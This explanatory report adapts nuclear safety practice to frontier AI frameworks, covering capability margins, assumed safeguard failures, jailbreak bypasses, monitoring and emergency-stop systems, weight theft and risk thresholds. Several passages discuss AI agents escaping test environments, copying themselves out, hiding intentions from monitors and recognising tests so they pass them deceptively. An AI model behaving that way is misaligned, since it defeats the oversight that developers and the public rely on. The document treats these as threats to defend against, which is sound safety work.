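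The hazard also grows with each generation of AI models. A new model can itself increase the possible harm, whereas building a better reactor does not make the river beside it rise. Harm beyond the planned worst case is therefore more likely, and there is less time to learn from accidents. Mengesha notes that the older safety regimes built up trust and working methods over decades, often after a shock. AI developers and governments would have to prepare before they had that experience.

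Provisions beyond the design basis suit rare events. If water came over a wall every spring, the owner would need a higher wall, however many pumps they had. Similarly, a developer whose models regularly exceed what its framework planned for needs a new planned worst case, or a halt until it has one. The incidents of 2026 came close enough together to raise this worry. Growth in capabilities strengthens the case for provisions that protect people while a developer revises its framework, but it weakens any case for using them instead of revising it.

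### Hazards that are harder to contain

A reactor has a fixed site, so crews know where to take the pumps and the authorities know which towns to evacuate, but a released AI model has no such boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that the range of settings in which people use frontier systems is too vast to list accurately, though it may be possible to describe a representative set. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that American aviation regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because its dangers depend on the aircraft it helps to fly. Customers can build a general-purpose AI model into products that its developer never sees.

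While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone. This is an advantage over a reactor, whose fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, the developer loses this advantage and most of what it could do in an emergency. The possibility of losing control of the weights strengthens the case for provisions that work before they get out, and for preparations by hospitals, software companies and others who may face the harm, while weakening the case for relying on the developer's own emergency measures afterwards.

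Nobody has authority over all of these groups. Mengesha argues that other safety regimes settle in advance who must notify whom. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within set times, and the IAEA provides a common vocabulary for describing how serious nuclear incidents are. AI harms are harder to fit into such schemes. A model might copy itself out of a company but fail to improve itself, and everyone would be unsure how serious that was.

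AI frameworks also differ from nuclear rules in who writes them. Laws now require some frameworks, but AI companies still choose most of the content. Mengesha expects companies to invest too little in preparing for failure, because they would pay for the preparation while the benefits spread across society. Companies may also prefer vague plans, which leave them more freedom when dealing with regulators and competitors.

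An AI company that writes its own safety rules has a reason to set its planned worst case too low. This strengthens the case for provisions that cover harms beyond that worst case, but it is also a reason to be wary of provisions the company writes itself. A backup plan that nobody outside the company can inspect may do little except reassure people.

### What a provision can save

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear history. According to the paper, engineers first tried to control the inherent weaknesses of early reactors by adding safety devices, then turned to inherently safe designs after disasters such as Chernobyl. It therefore recommends building human values into a model from the start of training instead of adding safeguards to a finished model.

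A model with no tendency to cause harm would be better than a dangerous one behind classifiers. But its developer would still need to know whether the training had worked, and the available tests cannot establish that with much confidence. The designers of new reactors still have to plan for accidents beyond the design basis, so the nuclear comparison does not support relying on only one of the two approaches.

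Extra provisions can also do damage. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to design-basis events from resilience to anything beyond them, which they consider much harder to achieve. More varied equipment and spare resources may help with surprises, but they can make a system more expensive and worse at handling the events its designers expected. They also warn against safety mechanisms that add new connections between parts of a system. If a company built one emergency control that could reach every copy of its model, the control would be valuable in a crisis but would also give an attacker a single target.

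A more fundamental objection is that some harms leave nothing to repair. Collman and colleagues argue that, with AI more capable than humans, stopping almost every catastrophic threat would not be enough. Mengesha agrees that prevention should come first where human survival is at stake, but replies that it will sometimes fail. Even a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of serious attempts will eventually let some through. Many of those would cause harm far short of extinction, and preparation could limit the damage.

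The claim that provisions reduce harm at an acceptable cost has the least direct support of the four. For reactors, the NRC could estimate how much its blackout rule had lowered the risk of core damage, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. The most encouraging example is from July 2026, when Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion that OpenAI had missed. It shows that a defender outside the AI company can limit the harm, but one case involving agents seeking test answers is weak evidence of how defenders would fare against a determined attacker.

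### Numbers borrowed from nuclear practice

Nuclear engineers also estimate how likely accidents are. Touzet and colleagues trace large-scale use of this method to an American reactor study of 1975. It gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with the older analysis. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed tests. Aircraft makers, for instance, must show that a plane can still climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

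Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the nuclear method to AI. Assessors work through a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then break a scenario into steps, for example

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, given the ability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors place each result in one of nine broad bands of likelihood and one of six bands of severity, because exact figures would be misleading. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the team adopts the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

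Even broad bands can be too narrow, because errors in each step multiply. If the three steps have probabilities of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the combined probability is 1 in 1,000. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The headline result is the highest risk level of any scenario, not the total. This keeps a severe risk from disappearing into an average, but it can understate the overall risk. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is nearly 10 per cent. A careful reader would need the table of all the scenarios that comes with the method. In 2025 the method was a spreadsheet in early user testing, so its estimates had no track record.

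Opponents of such estimates can argue that nuclear-style numbers would be falsely precise for AI. Reactor analysts have data on pumps and valves, while AI assessors would often be multiplying guesses. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look exact. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not certify submarines on the basis of probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. Its inspectors want evidence they can check, such as hull tests. Submarine engineers have still used probabilities to study new hazards that lack such evidence, including fires in lithium-ion batteries.

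Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish estimates of the chances that they will fail to foresee a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or be unable to protect against it, and of the risk that remains. If the first two chances were 5 per cent each, the third were 10 per cent, and all three were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 19 per cent. Critics would dispute every figure, but Collman and colleagues see this as an advantage because outsiders cannot challenge an assumption that a company keeps to itself. Rogero helped to write both this critique and the adapted nuclear method, so the two are not independent support for quantification.

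Both sides have a point, because a rough estimate can be good enough for some decisions and dangerous for others. It may help a company compare two threats or see why its experts disagree. But no one should ignore a possible catastrophe because a calculation puts its probability at one in a million, when the calculation is far more likely than that to be wrong.

A developer can also calculate how likely a disaster beyond the planned worst case would have to be to justify the cost of a provision against it. Suppose a provision costs $10 million a year and would prevent half the damage from a $100 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 can therefore both support the provision.

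## Requirements an AI framework could set for outcomes beyond its worst case

An AI developer can prepare for outcomes beyond its planned worst case by strengthening its safeguards while its models are still well short of a dangerous ability. It can also work out beforehand what would happen if each safeguard failed, and set up a response that works whatever the cause. Developers have already tried parts of all three measures.

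### A margin that growth uses up

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it) between the model being tested and one with the dangerous ability. The buffer was meant to give Anthropic enough warning to keep its promise to pause in time. Anthropic also planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that just missed the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, leaving only a 1.5-fold buffer (6 ÷ 4).

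Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It explained in its changelog that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might later need quantitative predictions. The new version of its policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

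The admission was honest, and a number that nobody can measure is falsely reassuring. But poor data are usually a reason for a larger margin, as in the American rule on natural hazards at nuclear reactors. Anthropic could have kept a minimum distance and widened it wherever its tests were weak. A stated figure such as "sixfold" would also let outsiders check the claim, at least in principle, which "sufficiently far" does not.

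By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and said its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This promise works like a margin, because the company does some of the work early when it cannot measure how close a model is to the threshold.

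The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of its abilities, and people who bypass or disable the safeguards. This is broader than Anthropic's buffer, which covered only the model's ability. But the code sets no number and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk, which leaves a company free to call almost any margin appropriate.

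*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that a company set the risk threshold for one safety level at one-hundredth of the threshold for the next. If the higher threshold were a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, before counting any safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. This margin is generous, but a company would have to estimate probabilities far smaller than the chance of a mistake in its own analysis.

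Time may be the most practical unit, because a company needs time to build better safeguards. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a dangerous ability grew at the same rate, then

months of margin = 3.6 × log₂(margin)

A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it would last about seven months. A sixfold margin would last about nine. A company that tests every six months and then needs four months to strengthen its safeguards would run out of time with either. The table shows the margin it would need.

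| Months between tests | Months to strengthen safeguards | Allowance for a sudden jump | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | None | 3.9-fold |
| 6 | 4 | None | 6.9-fold |
| 6 | 4 | 7 months | 26-fold |

Task length is only a proxy for harm. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person, and most of these tasks involve software. An attack may depend on materials or physical skills that the model can't supply, so another doubling of task length may add little danger. A small improvement can also add a lot of danger. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 50 to 90 per cent raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 0.1 to 35 per cent. A company should therefore measure its margin with the test closest to each harm, and use trends such as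 METR's to estimate how soon the margin will run out.

The trend can also change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. At the faster rate, a margin that would have lasted a year lasts just over six months.

A single model can also be ahead of the trend. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though its practical advantage in finding new flaws was unclear. This one model would have used up nearly all of a developer's seven-month margin on exploitation. Epoch AI and METR measured different abilities,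 so the match between their figures is partly a coincidence, but the Mythos case shows that a margin has to cover jumps as well as steady growth.

Margins also depend on tests that are hard enough to show what a model cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers justify releases partly by citing upper limits on risk. The post considers testing models on unsolved problems instead of benchmarks. These problems are hard to run out of, but nobody knows beforehand how difficult each one is, so a model's failure is hard to interpret.

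OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would apply to the gap in capability between AI and its overseers, so someone would have to measure both.

The main drawback of a margin is that safeguards start before anyone needs them. Suppose biologists send a model 10 million harmless requests a month and a classifier wrongly blocks one in 200. Starting the classifier seven months early would block 350,000 legitimate requests. Companies will be tempted to avoid this by arguing that a threshold is further away than it looks, especially when no test can prove them wrong.

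### Assuming that a safeguard has failed

European nuclear regulators had operators assume the loss of one safety function after another and calculate how long they would have before the fuel was damaged. An AI developer could do the same by assuming, for each of its safeguards, that it fails completely, then estimating how quickly harm would rise, what would still limit it, and how long staff would have to respond.

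Red-teaming doesn't answer these questions. If the testers fail to break a safeguard, the company has some evidence that the safeguard is strong, but still doesn't know what would happen if someone else broke it.

Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, at random, and users make 10,000 such requests a month. About ten get through. Then someone publishes a bypass that works for every user. While the bypass works, every request gets through, a thousand times as many as before. For anyone whose plan needs 20 separate answers, the chance that the filter misses all 20 requests rises from 1 in 10⁶⁰ to certainty.

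If a bypass like this circulates for one month in every 100, about 110 dangerous requests get through in an average month (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000), 100 of them because of the bypass. Making the filter ten times more accurate would cut the average only to 101, but closing the bypass within three days would cut it to about 20. A company that tracked only the filter's miss rate would probably work on accuracy, even though closing bypasses faster would stop more dangerous requests.

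Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. The system grades each jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy, and how much capability it gives an attacker. A safety framework could use these grades to decide which jailbreaks need a response within hours.

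Company plans already include some of this thinking. Anthropic's 2023 policy envisaged maximum response times for jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower but more thorough classifiers, and rapid procedures for new jailbreaks. If staff couldn't patch a jailbreak immediately, they would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. A stress test would check whether one attack could defeat several layers, which could happen if the company had trained both sets of classifiers on the same examples.

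The results for an invented company might look like this:

| Safeguard assumed to fail | How harm rises | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on one topic | Slowly, and only on that topic | Classifiers and account monitoring |
| Classifiers, for all users | Within hours of publication | Refusals, account bans and a patch |
| Monitoring | Unnoticed, for as long as the failure lasts | Other safeguards and reports from outside |
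| Isolation of a test environment | Quickly, if agents share the way out | The model's own restraint and an emergency stop |
| Protection of the weights | Permanently, as copies spread | Defences outside the company |

Five safeguards can fail in 31 combinations, and ten can fail in 1,023, so a company can't study them all. It could examine each failure alone, then each pair, then any larger group that shares a cause, such as a common login.

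Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has designed its network controls so that a single compromised task or supporting service should not open a route to the internet. This design resembles the nuclear practice of assuming the worst single failure. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests that use its own models to attack these boundaries. A fuller stress test would also assume a second failure.

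OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, went further in promising regular drills to "stress-test against the pressures of our business and our own culture", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Unfortunately, OpenAI later gave drills a lower priority. A drill, unlike a paper study, can show whether staff will interrupt an expensive training run because of an ambiguous alert.

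In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Stress-test results would fit naturally in that documentation. OpenAI also conceded that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The European nuclear tests had no pass mark, but an AI framework could set one:

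time from failure to severe harm > time to detect it + time to decide + time to stop it

If a failure would cause severe harm after three hours and staff can stop the model within one hour, the company passes. It fails if a thief takes weights that would be dangerous without safeguards, because staff can't stop the thief's copy. To pass, the company would need to protect the weights much more strongly or avoid creating the model.

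A stress test mostly takes staff time, so it costs little compared with a new safeguard. Publishing every detail would help attackers choose a target, so a company might publish the pass marks and results and show the rest to a regulator. The main weakness is that a company can choose lenient assumptions. The result changes completely if the company assumes that staff notice a bypass on the first day instead of the tenth, so outsiders should set at least some of the assumptions. The test also relies on the company's estimate of what its model can do, and if that is too low, the estimate of harm will be too.

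### Stopping a model within the hour

OpenAI's first framework also created a workstream to find new categories of risk as they emerge, which it called "unknown unknowns". The search is worthwhile, but it will always miss some risks. American reactor operators prepare for failures they haven't foreseen by keeping portable pumps they can use whatever has cut off the cooling. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is being able to notice that a model is doing something it shouldn't and stop it before anyone knows why.

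After the July breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring in several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

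The default matters more than the exact number of minutes. Suppose the system checks 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It will raise ten false alarms a day, so if there is one real emergency a month, staff will see about 300 false alarms for each real one. People in that position learn to assume that an alarm is false, but OpenAI's rule requires them to show that it is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, though the figure varies widely. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls this a "hidden operational tax". It is a substantial cost for a company whose competitors may not pay it. By 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses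 of its models, including all internal uses with tools.

That month the company also announced a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects all research jobs in which a model produces output, including training, tests and data processing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links the system to an earlier alert that had not led to the expected stop.

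According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system tells Control Room which job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. Stored permissions can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, while OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down its public services.

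At the target speeds, the whole process takes about an hour, of which the 35 seconds are only 1 per cent. If an escaped agent starts with one computer and doubles the number it controls every ten minutes, it will control 64 after an hour. If OpenAI cut each half-hour stage to ten minutes, the agent would control only about four by the time it stopped. Faster detection and decisions would help much more than a faster switch. For some high-risk alerts, OpenAI's monitors can already pause a job directly. None of these times includes the period before the monitors notice anything, which could be very long if a model has learned to hide its intentions.

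Control Room also stops model output if the system itself breaks down, so an attacker can't keep the models running by disabling the system. But a fault could halt every research project at once, and each false stop would strengthen the case for exemptions. An attacker who quietly took control of the system could also let a dangerous job continue.

Someone must also be willing to use the power to halt work. Mowshowitz proposed that four separate groups should have to approve risky decisions, and that each should have a "big red button" for halting work in an emergency. Giving more groups this power makes them less likely to miss a necessary stop, but it also increases the chance of a mistaken one. That risk seems acceptable for a short pause in research, because the company can restart the work the same day.

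### Withdrawing a model

A public model is harder to stop than an experiment because customers depend on it. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed that developers prepare contingency plans in case a very dangerous model gets past pre-release checks. Developers can restrict certain users, limit the number of requests, disable particular features, or shut the model down. The milder options are important because a company whose only option is a complete shutdown may wait too long to use it.

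Customers also need to know about these options in advance. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm. The developer could keep an older model ready to take over, and its contracts could state that it may withdraw access without notice. The standby model would use some computing power, and the contract terms might lose the developer some customers to suppliers that promise never to cut them off.

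None of these measures work once a developer has released the weights. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and the developer later asks them to delete it. If 99.9 per cent comply, ten copies remain, and each owner can make more. The people with the worst intentions are the least likely to comply. They can remove refusals by further training and run the model without any classifier the developer supplied. Developers of open models must therefore stress-test them before release, assuming that every removable safeguard is gone and that no recall will succeed. A margin also matters more for these models, because the developer can't correct an underestimate after release.

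### Warning other people

California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code sets the deadline for a first report according to the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some harm to health or property.

These deadlines suit regulators, who need to investigate and compare cases, but they are too slow for potential victims. A company whose servers are under attack from an escaped model needs a phone call within minutes, even if the developer can say only what it has observed. A framework should therefore require developers to warn affected people directly as well as file formal reports, and neither should have to wait until staff find the cause.

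Staff also need a way to report safety problems inside the company. OpenAI disclosed six further safety incidents on 16 September 2026 and was also introducing a new internal process for reporting such problems, Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A good process will increase the number of known incidents at first. Regulators and journalists who treat every increase as a sign of worsening safety will encourage companies to report less.

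### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so they could secure their own software. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model's release in this way, and OpenAI was preparing to release a cybersecurity product to a small group of partners.

Early access works without anyone having to predict who will attack. Once an organisation repairs a flaw, criminals, foreign governments and other AI models can no longer exploit it, even if someone later steals the weights.

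The head start lasted only about nine weeks. Anthropic announced the restriction in early April and launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class, on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If the selected organisations repaired 80 per cent of the serious flaws in those nine weeks, but only half of all users installed the repairs, 60 per cent of the original exposure would remain (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). Small hospitals and town councils, which weren't the kind of organisation Anthropic had chosen, would probably be among the last to update.

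Choosing a few partners gives those companies a commercial advantage and leaves others to wait. A wider programme would protect more software but would give attackers more chances to get access through a careless or dishonest participant. A framework could set a minimum head start and extend it if repairs were reaching users too slowly. The delay would mainly hurt the developer, which would lose revenue, and customers with legitimate uses for the model.

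Other defences have to come from society at large. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. If they are right, institutions may have time to adapt. If dangerous abilities spread faster than the researchers expect, society will need resilience even more but will have less of it.

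Disease surveillance is a good example. If cases of a new infection double every three days, detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier would let the response start with one-sixteenth as many cases. Early detection is just as useful against natural infections, so the spending isn't wasted even if nobody ever uses AI to make a weapon. It also helps against misuse of open or stolen models, which developers can't recall.

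An AI company can tell public authorities what it has found in testing, early enough for them to act, and it can help pay for defences. OpenAI includes defences against AI-enabled biological threats in its policy proposals. Companies can't run a country's hospitals, though, and shouldn't decide how they prepare. The danger is that companies will cite public preparations as a reason to release riskier models, leaving taxpayers to pay for the consequences while developers keep the revenue.

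### A sample clause

A framework could put the main requirements into a short clause:

> If a model, attacker or incident may have exceeded what our safeguards were designed for, and we cannot rule this out within 30 minutes, we will pause the affected activity, whatever the cause. We will restrict access, warn people at risk immediately and inform the authorities within 24 hours. We will resume the activity only after independent reviewers confirm that we have restored our stated margin. Every year we will estimate how quickly harm would rise if each safeguard failed, alone and together with others that could fail for the same reason, and publish the results. We will not count any of these measures when judging whether our primary safeguards are adequate.

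The last sentence is there because companies could use a clause like this to justify weaker primary safeguards. Suppose those safeguards stop 99 of every 100 serious attacks, and an emergency response would halve the harm from the one that gets through. If the company adds the emergency response and leaves the primary safeguards unchanged, the remaining harm halves. But if it relaxes those safeguards until three attacks get through, the remaining harm is 1.5 times what it was before the company had an emergency plan. Operators of American nuclear plants have already used portable equipment to support arguments for relaxing other requirements.

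OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks of a High model before release. Without the last sentence of the sample clause, a company could argue that its emergency plan makes a weaker classifier sufficient. Even with that sentence, staff may feel safer knowing the plan exists and unintentionally become less strict. An outside reviewer could guard against this by judging the primary safeguards without seeing the emergency plan.

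The company could also delete the sentence. Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted 13 months, and Anthropic has since argued that developers with weaker protections would set the pace if it paused alone. That is a serious argument against pausing for months, but a much weaker one against a short emergency stop, an annual stress test or a phone call to a victim, which do little harm to a company's competitive position.

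## Harms to rule out and risks to accept

An emergency stop helps only if somebody can use it before the harm happens. For some nuclear accidents, no response would be fast or large enough, so engineers have to design new reactors to prevent those accidents entirely.

### Accidents that designers must eliminate

Practical elimination means showing that an outcome is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. In its 2024 safety guide for new reactors, the IAEA reserves the term for sequences of events that could cause an "early" or "large" release of radioactive material and that nobody could mitigate by reasonably practicable means. A release is early if people nearby would need protection, such as evacuation, but probably would not get all of it in time. It is large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough.

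The IAEA prefers designers to show that the laws of nature make the accident impossible. The proof cannot depend on a pump starting or an operator pressing a button, and designers can rule out few accidents this way.

Steel can break, so designers have to show instead that a reactor vessel, the steel container around the core, is extremely unlikely to burst. A burst vessel could no longer hold or cool the core, and fragments could damage the containment. No safety system is designed to cope with a burst vessel. Designers therefore choose suitable steel, keep it as free of defects as possible, and make sure it can tolerate the defects that remain. They also need to know how defects grow, and operators inspect the vessel throughout its life. A calculated probability can support the argument, but the IAEA does not accept a low probability on its own.

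The IAEA asks designers to check the combined chance of accidents, because twenty accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million each would together exceed a target of at most 1 in a million. It still requires emergency plans for the accidents that designers claim to have eliminated.

### Which AI outcomes would qualify

An AI outcome is a harm to rule out if it is irreversible, too fast for a response and very large in scale. An outcome with only one or two of these features may be terrible, but a developer can plan a response to it.

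| Outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Time to respond | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Nobody can recall the pathogen, though vaccines may stop it | Days to months | Up to many millions of deaths |
| Irreversible loss of human control | No, by definition | Unknown | Possibly everyone |
| Theft of a dangerous model's weights | No, because the thief can make copies | Minutes to days for the theft, perhaps longer before an attack | Whatever the unguarded model makes possible |
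| Cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week | Mostly | Hours to days | Perhaps hundreds of deaths |

A pandemic qualifies only if it spreads faster than people can respond. Suppose a vaccine takes 100 days to develop and nothing else slows the disease. If cases double every seven days, one case becomes about 20,000 in that time. If they double every three days, one case becomes about 10 billion, more than the world's population. In reality the spread would slow long before that, but the vaccine would arrive too late for most people.

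A developer can aim to eliminate its own model's contribution to pandemics, but it cannot eliminate pandemics altogether, since some arise naturally and attackers may use other tools. Its goal is narrower than a reactor designer's, because the designer controls nearly everything that could burst the vessel.

Loss of control is the clearest example of a harm to rule out, but also the hardest to define precisely. An agent that escapes from a test and stops within the hour has not caused loss of control. A developer would have to identify earlier events that could lead to it, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and paying to keep itself running there. The IAEA recommends working backwards from the ways containment could fail and also reviewing every accident sequence from its start, and AI developers could do both.

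Stealing a model's weights does not itself kill anyone, but it takes away the developer's remaining means of limiting harm, much as a containment breach does for a reactor's operator. The theft also belongs among the harms to rule out if the model, without its safeguards, could help cause a pandemic that spreads too fast for any response to contain. Ordinary security is enough for a model that adds little to what people can already do.

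### What would count as proof

Nobody can steal or misuse a model that was never trained. Deciding not to train a dangerous model still would not meet the IAEA's standard for physical impossibility, because people could later reverse the decision. It also binds only one developer, who has to predict which training run would produce the dangerous ability. Even so, it is the best evidence available for ruling out a harm, since it does not rely on testing a finished model.

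Hardware limits can make one route of attack nearly impossible. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the only cable out of the building can carry 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights through the cable would take 200 days, even if an attacker controlled the software. But the cable's limit wouldn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, which might take only an afternoon.

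A developer can also try to show that the model lacks the ability. This works well when the model fails at much easier parts of the task, but that evidence disappears as models improve. Showing that a capable model never chooses to do something dangerous is harder. If it behaves well in n independent trials, the highest rate of bad behaviour that fits the result with 95 per cent confidence is about

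3 / n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 3/n. A developer would need about three million such trials to show a rate below 1 in a million, and a widely used model may face a million similar situations in a day.

A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, as the case for a reactor vessel does. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The argument therefore depends mostly on the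 misalignment being absent, much as the case for a vessel depends on the steel not breaking.

The four kinds of evidence may share a flaw. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment fivefold and they were independent, together they would cut the odds 625-fold (5⁴). But if a model able to deceive researchers would defeat all four, the combined reduction might be little more than fivefold.

Part of the company's assessment has some outside support. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though "low" is a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely".

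### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike steel, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee it will keep misalignment risks low, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In its August report, it also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes 5 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.6 per cent:

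(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1)

Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a dangerous model would recognise tests of this kind and always behave well in them. It would then pass 81 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), so a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10 to 8.3 per cent. After ten passes, the chance is still about 8.2 per cent. More tests of the same kind add almost nothing, because a model that can recognise them would pass every one.

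Researchers can gather evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation by studying its internal activity, or by training a copy directly on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, because AI systems might then have manipulated key evidence. No developer has published a case that would justify high confidence about a very capable model. Until one does, a developer that trains such a model accepts a risk of the worst outcomes and should say so.

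### Limits on probability and severity

Developers also accept some chance of less extreme harms, usually without saying how much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain how companies could set explicit limits, called risk thresholds, on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

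Other industries already use such limits. American aviation regulators say failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold can help a company decide where to put its capability threshold. Suppose a company will add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt one. If its model, without safeguards, raised each group's chance of success by 1 in 2 million, the total increase would be at the limit (20 ÷ 2,000,000). The company could put its capability threshold at that level, because a model that helped any more would need safeguards. If the model raised each group's chance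 by 1 in 10,000, the total increase would be 1 in 500, and safeguards would have to remove 99.5 per cent of it.

Risk thresholds can also become stricter as the possible harm grows, which most AI frameworks manage only in a few steps. One simple rule is

highest acceptable yearly chance = k / (number of deaths)ᵃ

Suppose the rule allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. With *a* = 1, it allows a 1 in a million chance of an event that kills a million, so both events have the same expected number of deaths. With *a* = 2, it allows only a 1 in a billion chance of the larger event. The choice of *a* is a moral judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones.

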